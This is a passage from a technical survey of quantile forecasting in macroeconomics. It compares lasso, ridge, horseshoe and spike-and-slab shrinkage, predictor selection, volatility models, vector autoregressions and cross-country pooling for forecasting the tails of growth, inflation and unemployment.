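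The lasso on all 126 predictors is the weakest method in four of the table's six columns, although a similar method did well in Manzan's study. A likely reason is that the two studies chose the penalty differently. Kynigakis and Panopoulou chose it on the last 24 months of each estimation window, a tenth of its length. Only two or three of those months should fall below a 10% quantile, so the choice must have been very noisy. Chi and colleagues used 240 months to choose the penalty, and Manzan avoided the problem by using simulation.

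Other methods in the table also rely on those 24 months, but a bad choice can do less damage. For instance, refitting the lasso's top ten predictors limits the number of coefficients. The studies also differ in horizon and period, so the penalty may not explain everything. One month ahead, the predictors may have less to add to the lags.

The lasso performed poorly for the mean as well as the tails. In Kynigakis and Panopoulou's mean forecasts, it raised the mean squared error by 12% for industrial production and 5% for employment, compared with an autoregression on up to 12 lags, but lowered the error by 3% for inflation. Principal components lowered the error by about 5% for production and employment and raised it by 4% for inflation.

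This study uses the same predictors and dates to forecast the mean and the tails, so it comes close to comparing them directly. But it reports error ratios for the mean and only test statistics for the quantiles, and it has no unpenalised model with all 126 predictors. It therefore can't show whether shrinkage improves forecasts of the tails more than forecasts of the mean.

#### Combining forecasts

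Kynigakis and Panopoulou found that quantile forecasts can also improve forecasts of the mean. One of their combinations is

$$0.25\,\hat q_{0.2}+0.50\,\hat q_{0.5}+0.25\,\hat q_{0.8}.$$

In the model with the lasso's top ten predictors, averaging the forecasts from three quantile regressions gave a mean squared error 7% lower than least squares for industrial production, 9% lower for inflation and 2% lower for employment. In the model with lags alone, the reductions were 3%, 1% and 4%. The check loss is less sensitive to extreme months than squared error is, and averaging three separately estimated regressions cancels some of their noise.

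Averaging the forecasts from all the models also significantly beat the benchmark from the 10% to the 80% quantile for all three variables. At many of these quantiles, the average had a more favourable test statistic than the best single model, which a forecaster couldn't have identified in advance. For mean forecasts, averaging did only about as well as the best model.

When Kynigakis and Panopoulou extended the sample to March 2024, forecasts became less accurate, mostly for production and employment and less so for inflation. For mean employment growth, the models with many predictors no longer beat even a random walk, which forecasts no change from the last value.

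### Inflation and model averaging

Bayesian model averaging is another way to restrain a long list of predictors. A researcher considers many regressions, each with a different subset of the predictors, and weights them by how probable the data make them. For quantile τ, the averaged coefficient on predictor i is

$$\bar\beta_{\tau,i}=\sum_m w_{\tau,m}\,\hat\beta_{\tau,i,m},$$

where $w_{\tau,m}$ is the weight on model m, and the coefficient is zero in every model that leaves the predictor out. Suppose that models containing import prices have a combined weight of 0.3 and give them an average coefficient of 0.5. The averaged coefficient is then 0.15. The method shrinks doubtful predictors heavily and leaves those that appear in nearly every plausible model almost unchanged. In this respect it resembles the horseshoe prior.

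*Quantile regression forecasts of inflation under model uncertainty* (Korobilis, 2017) applied model averaging separately at each quantile, so that a predictor could matter for high inflation and be dropped for low inflation. Using the quarterly US data available at the time of each forecast, its forecast distributions were more accurate and better calibrated than those from model averaging in an ordinary mean regression. They also compared well with those from popular nonlinear models of inflation.

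Both methods in the main comparison use model averaging, so the comparison supports letting the predictors differ across quantiles more than it supports shrinkage. An earlier version, *Quantile forecasts of inflation under model uncertainty* (Korobilis, 2015), also reports better forecast distributions than those from a mean regression without averaging, but that comparison changes both the averaging and the type of regression.

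A forecaster can also shrink a regression for the mean and take the quantiles from its forecast distribution. Taveeapiradeecharoen and Arwatchanakarn (2025) seem to have done this in *Forecasting Thai inflation from univariate Bayesian regression*, and they scored the results partly with a quantile-weighted continuous ranked probability score. The horseshoe, Dirichlet–Laplace and lasso priors did best at several horizons when the predictor set was large and the error variance was constant. Letting the variance change over time consistently made the forecasts worse, especially with many predictors.

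This is almost the opposite of Manzan's finding for US inflation, where an autoregression with changing variance was very hard to beat. US inflation was far more volatile in the 1970s than in the following decades, so a model whose variance could change had an advantage in Manzan's long sample. The Dirichlet–Laplace prior did well for Thai inflation but came last in Prüser and Huber's forecasts of US growth, so a prior's ranking in one application is a poor guide to its ranking in another.

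*Density Forecasts of Inflation*, by Lenza, Moutachaker and Paredes, applies a quantile regression forest, which averages many decision trees, to a large set of determinants of euro area inflation. The paper describes its forecasts as competitive with the best linear models and with surveys of forecasters. Its median forecasts moved closely with the European Central Bank's projections.

The US studies of the upper tail of inflation use different benchmarks, so their results don't necessarily conflict. Carriero and colleagues found that shrinkage reduced the loss at the 95% quantile by 15% to 27% one quarter ahead, compared with an unpenalised quantile regression, with only four predictors besides the lag. Manzan's lasso used 118 series and didn't beat its benchmark in the upper tail, but that benchmark was an autoregression with stochastic volatility. Shrinkage can greatly improve a quantile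 regression and still leave it no better than such an autoregression. A central bank that already forecasts inflation risk from past inflation and its changing volatility should therefore expect a smaller improvement than Carriero and colleagues report.

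## Selecting a few predictors or shrinking many

A forecaster with 200 predictors can shrink all the coefficients, discard most of the predictors, or do both. Ridge regression only shrinks, while running an unpenalised regression on ten promising series only discards. The lasso does both, so when it forecasts well, most of its accuracy may come from the shrinkage. Good forecasts therefore don't establish that selection helped or that the surviving predictors are the ones that matter.

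Whether to select a few predictors or shrink many depends on how the signal is spread among them. *Inference for High-Dimensional Sparse Econometric Models* (2012) defines a sparse model as one in which far fewer predictors than observations have nonzero coefficients, though nobody knows in advance which ones. In a dense model, many predictors each matter a little. *Machine Learning Methods Economists Should Know About* (2019) points out that the lasso often doesn't need exact sparsity. It can be enough that a few predictors matter substantially and the rest have very little explanatory power. But the lasso penalty tends to work badly when the signal is dense.

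### Two nearly identical predictors

When two credit spreads are nearly identical, the lasso's choice between them is a matter of chance. A simple example illustrates how much this affects the forecast. Suppose that two spreads and the outcome all have variance 1, and that the spreads have a correlation of 0.98. In the data so far, the first spread has a correlation of 0.50 with the outcome and the second 0.49. After a few more quarters of data, these two correlations are swapped. The table shows the coefficients from penalised least squares, where the arithmetic is simpler than with the check loss. The penalties added to half the mean squared error are 0.1Σ|β| for the lasso and 0.05Σβ² for ridge.

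| Correlations with the outcome | Lasso coefficients | Ridge coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.49 | 0.40 and 0 | 0.28 and 0.20 |
| 0.49 and 0.50 | 0 and 0.40 | 0.20 and 0.28 |

The lasso's selection has reversed completely but its forecast has hardly changed, so a stable forecast is not evidence that the selection is stable. The gap between the two spreads has a standard deviation of only 0.2, so the old and new forecasts typically differ by 0.08, compared with a standard deviation of 0.40 for the forecast itself.

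An arbitrary choice between similar predictors is usually harmless, but it may matter when the two spreads diverge, as they can in the quarters that tail forecasts are meant for. If a crisis pushes the first spread to 6 and the second to 4, the lasso forecasts 2.4 with one selection and 1.6 with the other, while ridge forecasts 2.5 and 2.3.

### The dense case in forecasts of the mean

Ridge does well here because it distinguishes between what the predictors share and what separates them. Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri (2021), in *Economic Predictions with Big Data*, compare sparse and dense models, and they describe ridge as a regression on principal components that shrinks the important components less. In least squares, ridge multiplies the coefficient on a component with variance d by

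$$\frac{d}{d+\lambda}.$$

The sum of the two spreads corresponds to a component with variance 1.98 and their difference to one with variance 0.02. With λ = 0.1, ridge keeps 95% of the coefficient on the sum and 17% of the coefficient on the difference. Macroeconomic series tend to move together, so a large dataset has a few components with large variances and many with tiny ones. Ridge and factor models should then give similar forecasts if the large components contain most of the signal. De Mol, Giannone and Reichlin applied dense methods of this kind to large economic datasets in 2008.

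This also means that the same model can be sparse in one set of predictors and dense in another. If only the first principal component matters, the model has one useful predictor when written in components and perhaps 130 when written in the original series. Giannone and colleagues examine sparsity in the original series because economists are tempted to interpret those.

A spike-and-slab prior can accommodate both selecting a few predictors and shrinking many. It sets each coefficient to zero with probability 1 − q and otherwise draws it from a normal distribution with variance σ²γ², where σ² is the error variance. Both q, the share of predictors included, and γ², which controls the shrinkage of those that remain, can be estimated from the data. For the same expected share of explained variance, a model with more predictors needs a smaller prior variance for each coefficient. With 130 predictors,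 this variance is about a quarter of what it is with 30.

Giannone and colleagues estimated this model on six datasets from macroeconomics, finance and microeconomics. One covers monthly growth in US industrial production from 1960 to 2014, with 130 FRED-MD predictors. The best-fitting models for that dataset included about 23% of the predictors, or 30, but the selection changed from one posterior draw to the next, and no predictor was clearly excluded. Only the dataset on US murder rates showed a clear sparse pattern. Giannone and colleagues call the usual belief in a short list of relevant predictors an "illusion of sparsity".

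Out-of-sample forecasts supported this. Averages over models with at most five or ten predictors were generally less accurate than averages over models of every size, except, again, for murder rates. Choosing a single small model was typically worse still. For industrial production, however, models with about 30 predictors also fitted better than very large ones, so those results don't favour keeping every predictor.

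#### How much depends on the prior

Fava and Lopes (2020), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Sparsity*, argue that the prior makes the data look dense. They examined the coefficients of the included predictors and found many concentrated around zero. In a dataset on economic growth across countries, the model included one predictor 62% of the time, though an economist would probably have dropped it because its coefficient was equally likely to be positive or negative.

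Fava and Lopes also added two series of random numbers to each dataset. In the industrial production data, the model included one 12% of the time and the other 21%, not far below the 23% for predictors in general. When they replaced the normal distribution for nonzero coefficients with a fatter-tailed one, the model selected fewer predictors.

This is a good objection to reading q as a count of the predictors that matter. It weakens the forecasting results less, because including a predictor with a coefficient near zero barely changes the forecast. Fava and Lopes also agree that they can't identify a distinct set of relevant predictors in these data. The dispute is mainly over how many relevant predictors there are, and neither side offers a reliable way to identify them.

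### Shrinking first and removing predictors afterwards

All of this concerns the mean. A quantile could be sparser, since a predictor might affect recessions and nothing else. Kohns and Szendrei (2021), in *Decoupling Shrinkage and Selection for the Bayesian Quantile Regression*, looked for quantile-specific lists in forecasts of US GDP growth, using 229 FRED-QD series and data up to the end of 2019. Their method separates the two operations that the lasso combines:

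1. Estimate the quantile regression with a horseshoe prior, keeping every predictor, and store the posterior draws of the coefficients.
2. In each draw, pull every coefficient $b_j$ toward zero by the amount below, and set it to exactly zero if that amount exceeds its size:

$$\frac{1}{|b_j|^{\kappa}\sum_t x_{j,t}^2}.$$

3. Choose κ, which controls how harshly the rule treats small coefficients, with a criterion that balances the in-sample check loss at that quantile against the number of predictors left.
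4. Forecast with the thinned draws, and record how often each predictor survives.

With 100 quarters of standardised data and κ = 2, a coefficient of 0.5 falls only to 0.46, while a coefficient of 0.2 becomes zero. Step 2 comes from a search for a smaller model that reproduces the full model's fitted quantile. It doesn't re-estimate the coefficients from the outcomes, so the surviving predictors keep the benefit of the earlier shrinkage.

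#### What removal does to the forecasts

The next table compares the horseshoe forecasts before and after removal. Better forecasts have a lower left-tail score (a weighted continuous ranked probability score) and a higher log score.

| Quarters ahead | Left-tail score before | After | Log score before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.988 | 0.948 | −0.86 | −0.90 |
| 2 | 0.804 | 0.794 | −0.56 | −1.06 |
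| 3 | 0.833 | 0.817 | −0.65 | −1.59 |
| 4 | 0.773 | 0.761 | −0.66 | −0.93 |

Removing predictors lowered the left-tail loss by 4% one quarter ahead and by 1% to 2% at longer horizons. Kohns and Szendrei don't test whether these differences are significant, and I think they are too small to show that the discarded predictors were harmful. The log score got worse at every horizon. Three quarters ahead, the density that the forecasts assigned to a typical outcome fell by about 60%. The log score is very sensitive to outcomes to which a forecast gave almost no probability, so a few quarters could account for much of the drop.

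They also tried the removal rule with κ fixed at 2. The resulting lists were much shorter and looked far more certain, because most predictors were almost always included or almost always excluded. But a harsh rule can produce such lists even when the data are not informative, and this version had a worse log score than the adaptive one at every horizon.

#### How many predictors survive

The number of predictors kept depends heavily on the prior used in the first step. The table shows average model sizes for the lower tail (the 5% to 15% quantiles), the middle (45% to 55%) and the upper tail (85% to 95%). The horseshoe and lasso rows use the adaptive removal step, while the spike-and-slab prior selects predictors itself. The last two columns give left-tail scores for full distributions built from the separate quantiles, either by smoothing the simulated forecasts directly or by fitting a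 skewed t-distribution, as Adrian and colleagues did.

| Prior | Quarters ahead | Lower tail | Middle | Upper tail | Score, direct smoothing | Score, skewed t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso | 1 | 1.5 | 3.1 | 1.1 | 1.088 | 0.949 |
| Horseshoe | 1 | 9.0 | 9.6 | 8.2 | 0.948 | 0.918 |
| Spike-and-slab | 1 | 13.0 | 19.2 | 14.7 | 1.492 | 1.061 |
| Lasso | 4 | 1.4 | 2.7 | 1.1 | 0.809 | 0.718 |
| Horseshoe | 4 | 7.5 | 7.3 | 7.1 | 0.761 | 0.723 |
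| Spike-and-slab | 4 | 9.1 | 13.0 | 8.5 | 1.038 | 0.710 |

With the skewed t-distribution, the three scores for year-ahead forecasts are within 2% of each other, even though the lower-tail models contain between one and nine predictors on average. We therefore can't tell from the year-ahead forecasts whether one predictor matters or nine. The differences in accuracy are larger one quarter ahead.

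The short lists also do not refute the case for dense models. In simulations by Giannone and colleagues, when the predictors explained only 5% of the outcome's variance, the estimated share of useful predictors clustered near zero, which would lead a researcher to overstate sparsity. The extra noise in tail coefficients could likewise lead a selection method to keep few predictors in the tails, even if many have small effects.

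#### Which predictors survive

In forecasts one quarter ahead, the horseshoe prior kept national accounts series, such as consumption and investment, at nearly every quantile. Employment and household balance sheets mattered more for the upper tail. A year ahead, interest rates and consumer sentiment mattered more for the lower tail, and money, credit and the balance sheets of firms and other non-household borrowers mattered more for the upper tail.

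The national accounts series look like a stand-in for current GDP growth. Kohns and Szendrei found that the first principal component of the four most frequently included ones was highly correlated with current growth. They see this as departing from Adrian and colleagues' finding that current growth mainly helps to forecast the median. But a predictor that shifts the whole distribution has the same nonzero coefficient at every quantile, so it should appear on every list. Inclusion frequencies don't show how a series' coefficients differ across quantiles, which we'd need to know to tell whether it is especially informative about recessions.

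The most important predictors also changed over time. Price series were prominent in the mid to late 1980s, while employment, interest rates and non-household balance sheets became more important for the lower tail around 2008. These changes were fairly gradual with the horseshoe prior, but with the lasso and spike-and-slab priors, a predictor seldom kept a high inclusion probability for more than one quarter.

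### Screening 243 series

Chen and Lee (2024), in *Predictive Quantile Regression with High-Dimensional Predictors*, discard predictors without shrinking the coefficients of those that remain. They forecast the 5% quantile of US GDP growth one quarter ahead, using 243 FRED-QD series from 1987 to 2022. Their simpler algorithm builds the model one predictor at a time:

1. Run a quantile regression on the predictors chosen so far, and record whether each outcome fell below the fitted line.
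2. For each remaining candidate, use least squares to remove the part that the chosen predictors explain.
3. Calculate the correlation between what is left of the candidate and the record from step 1, and add the candidate with the strongest correlation, positive or negative.
4. Repeat up to a preset limit, then choose the number of predictors with an information criterion and run an unpenalised quantile regression on them.

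In an 80-quarter window, the criterion accepts a sixth predictor only if it lowers the in-sample check loss by about 7%.

The third step has few tail observations to use, since only about four of 80 outcomes should fall below a 5% line. If the leftover part of a candidate averages zero over the window, the correlation is proportional to that part's average value just before those four bad quarters. The method therefore favours whichever series happened to be most unusual at the time.

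A rough calculation shows how easily this can go wrong. Suppose a predictor has a correlation of 0.5 with next quarter's growth, and both are normally distributed. In the first round, its correlation in step 3 would be about 0.40 at the median and 0.24 at the 5% quantile. A useless predictor's correlation would vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.11 at either quantile. Among 243 independent useless predictors, the largest correlation would typically be about 0.34, so the useful predictor would probably stand out at the median but not at the 5% quantile. Real series are correlated with each other, which makes the largest useless correlation smaller, but few macroeconomic series have a correlation of 0.5 with next quarter's growth.

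Chen and Lee's own simulations show a similar pattern, even though they used 200 observations, quantiles no more extreme than 20% and 80%, and very large effects for the four useful predictors. With strongly persistent predictors, the simpler algorithm found exactly the right set in 25 of 50 simulations at the median, but in only one at the 20% quantile and six at the 80% quantile. It always found the four useful predictors, so its only mistakes were including useless ones. It also forecast much better than the lasso in that setting, but sparse simulations with strong signals are the best case for screening.

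#### The series it selected

With 80-quarter windows, the simpler algorithm selected unit labour costs in manufacturing most often, in 48% of the 61 windows. Consecutive windows share 79 of their 80 quarters, so a clearly important predictor should have appeared in nearly all of them. Household assets, the Fed's policy rate, weekly working hours and new claims for unemployment benefits were also common choices. With 120-quarter windows, consumer loans and unemployment claims were chosen most often, each in 52% of windows.

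The top five series for the two big recessions did not overlap. In 2007–09 they included service-sector employment, the Baa bond yield, stock prices and oil prices. From 2020 to 2022, unemployment claims and working hours dominated. Chen and Lee conclude that work on growth risk should pay more attention to the labour market, and claims are probably their best candidate. With the longest window, the algorithms selected claims for all 11 forecasts from 2020 onward, including the first, which used pre-pandemic data.

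They also added the NFCI to the dataset. The simpler algorithm selected it in only three of the 61 shorter windows, and never for the pandemic period. Chen and Lee say this contradicts the finding of Adrian and colleagues that the NFCI predicts growth risk. I don't think it does, because FRED-QD contains close substitutes for some of the series in the NFCI, which may therefore add little once the algorithm has picked a bond yield and a stock index. The NFCI did improve Ortiz and Rodrigo's lower-tail forecasts, even alongside 123 other series.

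Chen and Lee report forecast errors for their simulations but not for GDP growth. Their application therefore shows which predictors the screening selects, but not whether a model using them forecasts better than ridge, the horseshoe or the two-predictor model.

### Should each quantile have its own list?

The argument for separate lists is that selection based on the mean can combine predictors that matter in different parts of the distribution. Kohns and Szendrei found that mean regressions tended to select groups of variables that were important in the tails as well as at the median. The mean forecasts were most closely correlated with the middle and upper quantiles in calm periods, and became more correlated with the lower quantiles in recessions. A forecaster couldn't tell from a single list for the mean which predictors were selected because of recessions.

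Selection is least reliable in the tail. Kohns and Szendrei simulated data with a handful of useful predictors among 100 and graded each selection on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. With 100 observations and normal errors, the horseshoe with adaptive removal scored 0.78 at the median and 0.55 at the 5% quantile. With 500 observations, or 125 years of quarterly data, the scores were 0.90 and 0.71.

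For forecasting, I think this favours keeping most predictors in the model, letting their coefficients differ across quantiles, and shrinking them enough to control the noise. The next step can't restore a predictor that selection wrongly dropped, whereas a small coefficient on a useless series does little harm to the forecast. Selection is easier to defend as a way to describe a forecast already made with the full model.

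### What a policymaker can read into a list

If a model of the 5% quantile keeps unemployment claims as a predictor, that model's forecast relies on them, which can help staff explain why their estimate of risk has risen. The explanation is more credible if claims, or at least labour market series in general, are also selected under other priors and in neighbouring quarters. It is safer to base the explanation on groups of related series than on individual ones, because the combined weight on similar series is easier to estimate than the split between them.

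A series missing from the list may still be relevant. A bond spread may be absent because the method had already selected a similar one, or because its effect was too small to detect with four bad quarters. If the list changes next quarter, the sources of risk haven't necessarily changed. Staff can check by forecasting with both the old and new lists. If the two forecasts are close, the change in the list probably means little.

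Selecting a predictor doesn't show that it causes the outcome. Unemployment claims can help predict a recession because employers start laying people off before output falls, but making claims harder to file would make the series a worse predictor without reducing the risk of a recession.

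## When a smaller or different model forecasts as well

Shrinkage can almost halve a quantile regression's tail loss, as it did in the unemployment model of Chi and colleagues, but the regression may still forecast no better than a model with a few parameters. Most tests of such small models use the small growth-at-risk regression as the benchmark, so readers have to combine results from separate studies to compare them with large shrunken models.

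### Is anything beyond the mean predictable?

In *When Is Growth at Risk?*, Plagborg-Møller, Reichlin and colleagues (2020) tested predictors of growth in 13 advanced economies and concluded that none gave a precise early warning about any feature of the growth distribution except its mean.

Their doubt starts from the overlap between financial and real data. The NFCI moves closely with an index built only from non-financial series. By the time the NFCI shows tight conditions, the economy has often already weakened, so a forecaster who watches production and payrolls may learn little more from it.

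They extracted two factors from FRED-MD to separate the two kinds of information. A global factor captures what all the series share, and a financial factor captures what the financial series share beyond that. They compared three quantile regressions for US growth: one with only current growth, one that adds the global factor, and one that adds both factors. The first estimates used data from 1975 to early 1984, and the exercise ran to 2019.

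With the global factor in the model, the predicted mean fell sharply around the 2007–09 recession. Adding the financial factor brought no clear further improvement. One quarter ahead, the models with and without it assigned almost the same density to actual growth, and a year ahead it gave only a very small advantage. All three models gave a low probability to the downturn of early 2008. The predicted skewness had no discernible relation to recessions.

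Financial data might still help because they are released earlier. Plagborg-Møller and colleagues replayed the release calendar from 2005 onward, with interest rates and stock prices available a day after each month ends and industrial production after about 16 days. They found that having the financial data earlier improved forecasts of current-quarter growth only marginally. In early 2020, forecasts from the model with financial data fell sooner, but no model predicted a collapse close to the actual size.

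This is weaker evidence about the 5% quantile than about the distribution as a whole. The score covers all outcomes, so an improvement confined to the tail would barely change it. The global factor also draws on financial series, so the smaller model already contains part of their information. Noise may also have hidden a real effect, because the first forecasts used only 36 quarters of data and no shrinkage. With normal errors, each extra coefficient raises the expected loss at the 5% quantile by about 6% in those first forecasts, and by about 1% by 2019. A financial factor that truly lowered the loss by 5% would therefore have looked harmful at first. However, a separate analysis that let an algorithm select among individual predictors reached the same pessimistic conclusion.

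Other studies do find a link between financial conditions and the lower tail of growth. Adrian, Grinberg and colleagues (2018), in *The Term Structure of Growth-at-Risk*, estimated quantile regressions jointly for 11 advanced economies and found that the 5% quantile of growth responds more to financial conditions than the median or the upper quantiles do. A larger estimated response doesn't guarantee a better forecast, though. Three of the sceptics, Reichlin, Ricco and Hasenzagl, had reported a partial exception in *Financial Variables as Predictors of Real Growth Vulnerability*. They found that credit spreads gave limited advance information, but that nonfinancial leverage (borrowing by households and firms outside finance) gave a leading signal for the low quantile.

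The best out-of-sample evidence that the predictors move more than the mean comes from unemployment. In the test by Chi and colleagues, the shrunken regression's loss was 28% below that of the historical quantile at τ = 0.95, but only 7% below it at the median. If the predictors moved only the mean, and both the predicted mean and the remaining errors were normal, the percentage reduction would be the same at every quantile. This evidence isn't conclusive, because unemployment forecasts jump up in recessions and rarely jump down, and a mean that moves this way can produce uneven gains by itself.

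Plagborg-Møller and colleagues acknowledge that growth risk may also involve changing volatility. If only the mean and variance change, forecasters don't need a separate regression for every quantile.

### Tails from a moving mean and variance

A volatility model forecasts a mean $\mu_t$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_t$, and gets every quantile from one formula:

$$q_{\tau,t}=\mu_t+z_\tau\sigma_t.$$

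Here $z_\tau$ is the quantile of the standardised errors, which is −1.645 at τ = 0.05 if they are normal.

Every observation helps to estimate these quantities. A quarter of slightly above-average growth says almost nothing about where a 5% regression line should go, but it does help to locate the centre and measure the spread. With normal errors and a constant mean and variance, the estimated quantile has variance

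$$\frac{\sigma^2}{T}\left(1+\frac{z_\tau^2}{2}\right).$$

The volatility model's estimate of the 5% quantile has a sampling variance of 2.4σ²/T, compared with 4.5σ²/T for quantile regression. At the 1% quantile, the variances are 3.7σ²/T and 13.9σ²/T. The gap widens with more predictors. With 30 coefficients in the equation for the mean, the variances at the 5% quantile are about 31σ²/T and 134σ²/T, because the volatility model estimates all 30 coefficients with the precision of least squares and only one additional parameter, the spread.

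The normal formula relies on an assumption about the shape of the errors. Suppose the errors actually follow a t-distribution with four degrees of freedom, which has fat tails, scaled to a variance of 1. The true 5% quantile is −1.51, while the formula gives −1.64, which is slightly too low and raises the check loss by less than 1%. At the 1% quantile, the true value is −2.65 and the formula gives −2.33. This error is more than twice as large and in the more dangerous direction, because it understates the tail risk. For the quantiles that macroeconomists usually forecast, a somewhat wrong shape can therefore increase the loss much less than noisy coefficients do.

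#### GARCH

GARCH, a standard tool for financial returns, updates the variance after each forecast error $e_t$:

$$\sigma_{t+1}^2=\omega+\alpha e_t^2+\beta\sigma_t^2.$$

With ω = 0.1, α = 0.2 and β = 0.7, the long-run variance is 1. If growth comes in 3 points below its forecast after a calm spell, the variance rises to 2.6, and the 5% quantile moves from 1.6 to 2.7 points below the mean. Growth 3 points above its forecast would widen the distribution just as much. In both cases, the forecast distribution widens only after the surprise has happened.

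Even so, a model with three variance parameters can forecast well. Brownlees and Souza (2021), in *Backtesting global Growth-at-Risk*, forecast growth in 24 OECD countries with GARCH models and with quantile regressions on several proposed measures of downside risk, including the NFCI. The two approaches performed similarly, and the simple GARCH model above was, if anything, more accurate.

*Comparison of Models for Growth-at-Risk Forecasting* reports the opposite for the United States, where GARCH-type models did worse at the 5% and 10% levels. The choice of country could explain the disagreement, because the NFCI describes US financial conditions and a quantile regression that uses it may forecast best for the United States.

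#### Vector autoregressions

A vector autoregression forecasts several variables together, each from the past values of all of them. In *Capturing Macroeconomic Tail Risks with Bayesian Vector Autoregressions*, Carriero, Clark and Marcellino (2022) let the variance of each variable's shocks change over time and asked whether this could reproduce the patterns that made quantile regression popular.

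In their example, the forecast for growth in one quarter is normal with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. As a recession begins, the mean falls to −2 and the standard deviation rises to 2. The 5% quantile then drops from −1.65 to −5.29, while the 95% quantile falls only from 1.65 to 1.29. The lower tail moves far more than the upper one, although both distributions are symmetric.

Their model has five variables: GDP growth, unemployment, inflation, the Fed's policy rate and the NFCI. With four lags of each, every equation has 20 slopes, which a Minnesota prior shrinks. The prior is as tight as the conventional one for quantile regression, and it shrinks the slopes on older lags further. So this model also relies on shrinkage, but applies it to the mean, where there is less noise to remove.

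A second version allows skewed forecasts by adding a common volatility factor that also affects the mean. The table gives quantile scores for GDP growth relative to the two-predictor quantile regression. The forecasts use the macroeconomic data available at each date.

| Model | τ | 1985–2019, 1 quarter | 1985–2019, 4 quarters | 1985–2021, 1 quarter | 1985–2021, 4 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
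| Changing volatility | 0.05 | 1.14 | 1.02 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Changing volatility | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Common volatility factor | 0.05 | 1.01 | 1.11 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Common volatility factor | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.66 |

Up to 2019, the small quantile regression was a little better at the 5% quantile and clearly worse at the 95% quantile. Only the upper-tail differences are significant. Carriero and colleagues claim only that allowing for asymmetry brought no consistent gain, not that the true distribution is symmetric.

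In the longer sample, the eight pandemic quarters account for about two thirds of the small regression's total loss at the 5% quantile one quarter ahead. For the last quarter of 2020, that regression put the 5% quantile of growth at 13.5% and the 95% quantile at −2.1%, so the quantiles crossed. The vector autoregression's quantiles were in the right order, at −20.0% and 23.4%, but the range was too wide to be useful.

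Simulations in the same study support the idea that assuming the wrong distribution shape can hurt forecasts less than estimation noise does. Even when the artificial data had strongly skewed shocks, the symmetric model forecast tail risk at least as well as quantile regression, which doesn't assume symmetry. The version with the common volatility factor did best.

Some large shrunken quantile regressions did better against a similar benchmark. For example, the 29-predictor model with a Minnesota prior scored 0.91 at the 5% quantile one quarter ahead. But that model had many more predictors than the vector autoregression, so the difference may have little to do with quantile regression itself.

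A fairer comparison would give both approaches the same long list of predictors and let both use shrinkage. Carriero and colleagues summarise their earlier study, which did this for forecasts of current-quarter growth and found that Bayesian regressions with changing volatility beat quantile regressions. This is probably the strongest result against recommending shrunken quantile regression, though it may not hold at longer horizons.

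#### Switching between regimes

The mean and variance can also change abruptly. *Understanding Growth-at-Risk* describes a model that switches between two regimes, one with high growth and low volatility and the other with low growth and high volatility. Financial and economic indicators affect the probability of a switch.

Suppose that growth is normal with a mean of 3% and a standard deviation of 1.5 in good times, and a mean of −2% and a standard deviation of 3 in bad times. If the probability of bad times rises from 5% to 30%, the 5% quantile falls from about −0.3% to −4.9%, while the 95% quantile barely changes, from 5.4% to 5.2%. The predictors change only this probability, but a linear quantile regression would have to approximate the result with separate slopes for every quantile.

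### Pooling across countries

Data from 30 countries include many more recessions than the few that one country has had since the 1970s. A panel model can pull each country's coefficients toward the average across countries instead of toward zero. The earlier formula for the best multiplier then applies to each country's deviation from that average, with the true variance of the coefficient across countries in place of β². Pooling, like shrinkage toward zero, should therefore be stronger in the tails.

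But countries tend to have recessions at the same time. If the estimation errors of any two countries have a correlation of 0.3, averaging 11 countries reduces the noise only as much as averaging 2.8 independent ones would. With 33 countries the figure is 3.1, so the extra 22 add little. A common factor, which captures the shocks that countries share, can make the remaining errors more independent.

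#### Eleven economies

In *Investigating Growth-at-Risk Using a Multicountry Nonparametric Quantile Factor Model*, Clark, Huber and colleagues (2024) modelled growth quantiles for the United States and ten European economies, using past growth and the European Central Bank's index of financial stress as predictors. They combined a horseshoe prior centred on the cross-country average with a common factor for each quantile and, in some versions, regression trees that allow nonlinear effects. Forecasts began in 1990, and the benchmark was a separate unpenalised quantile regression for each country.

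The best version overall used trees, other countries' data and the common factor. One quarter ahead, its left-tail score beat the benchmark in every country except the United States, where the ratio of its score to the benchmark's was 1.02. A year ahead, it beat the benchmark in 8 of the 11 countries, all but the United States, Denmark and the United Kingdom, which had the worst ratio, 1.08. The gains were larger in the right tail, with year-ahead ratios of 0.70 for France and 0.74 for Italy.

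The left-tail ratios are better when 2020 and 2021 are included, and before the pandemic the model without the common factor did as well as the one with it. Centring the prior on the cross-country average rather than on zero typically made only a small difference. Putting a horseshoe prior on the original small regression, with no foreign data, improved slightly on the benchmark in nearly every country one quarter ahead. Pooling in the strict sense therefore probably explains only part of the improvement.

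#### Thirty-three economies

Huber and colleagues report a much bigger improvement. They forecast growth one quarter ahead for 33 countries from 2000 to 2023 and compared their panel model with a separate quantile regression for each country. Both models used domestic growth, inflation, the real exchange rate and four measures of temperature shocks.

The panel model's loss was 34% lower on average across the ten quantiles from 1% to 10%. Its relative score was 0.49 at the 1% quantile, 0.68 at 5% and 0.74 at 10%. The ten-quantile average was below 1 in every country, ranging from 0.42 in Sweden to 0.99 in Thailand, but the panel model did worse at some individual quantiles, scoring 1.33 for Canada at the 5% quantile and 2.05 for Australia at the 1% quantile.

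The benchmark is weak in the far tail. Each country's regression has eight coefficients, and the first estimates used 82 quarters, in which fewer than one outcome should fall below the 1% quantile, so almost any constraint on the coefficients would help there. At the 5% quantile, if errors are normal, estimation noise raised the benchmark's loss by about 22% in the first estimates and 10% in the last. Removing all of that noise would give a score between about 0.82 and 0.91, which would not fully explain the reported 0.68.

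The common factor probably accounts for most of the 34% reduction in loss. Huber and colleagues' full model had a relative score of 0.70 against a version without the factor. Dividing 0.66 by 0.70 gives 0.94, which suggests that pooling and smoothing the coefficients lowered the loss by only about 6%. The factor also responds to oil prices and a global interest rate, which the country regressions lack, so part of the 34% reflects added information. A volatility model for each country would have been a tougher benchmark, especially given what Brownlees and Souza found for 24 OECD countries.

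### Combining quantile forecasts

Because the check loss is convex, the loss of an average forecast can't exceed the average loss of the forecasts in it. Suppose two models put the 5% quantile of growth at −4% and 0%, and growth turns out to be −1%. Their losses are 0.15 and 0.95, an average of 0.55, while the average forecast of −2% has a loss of 0.05. An average forecast can still have a higher loss than the best model, which is why forecasters are tempted to estimate the weights.

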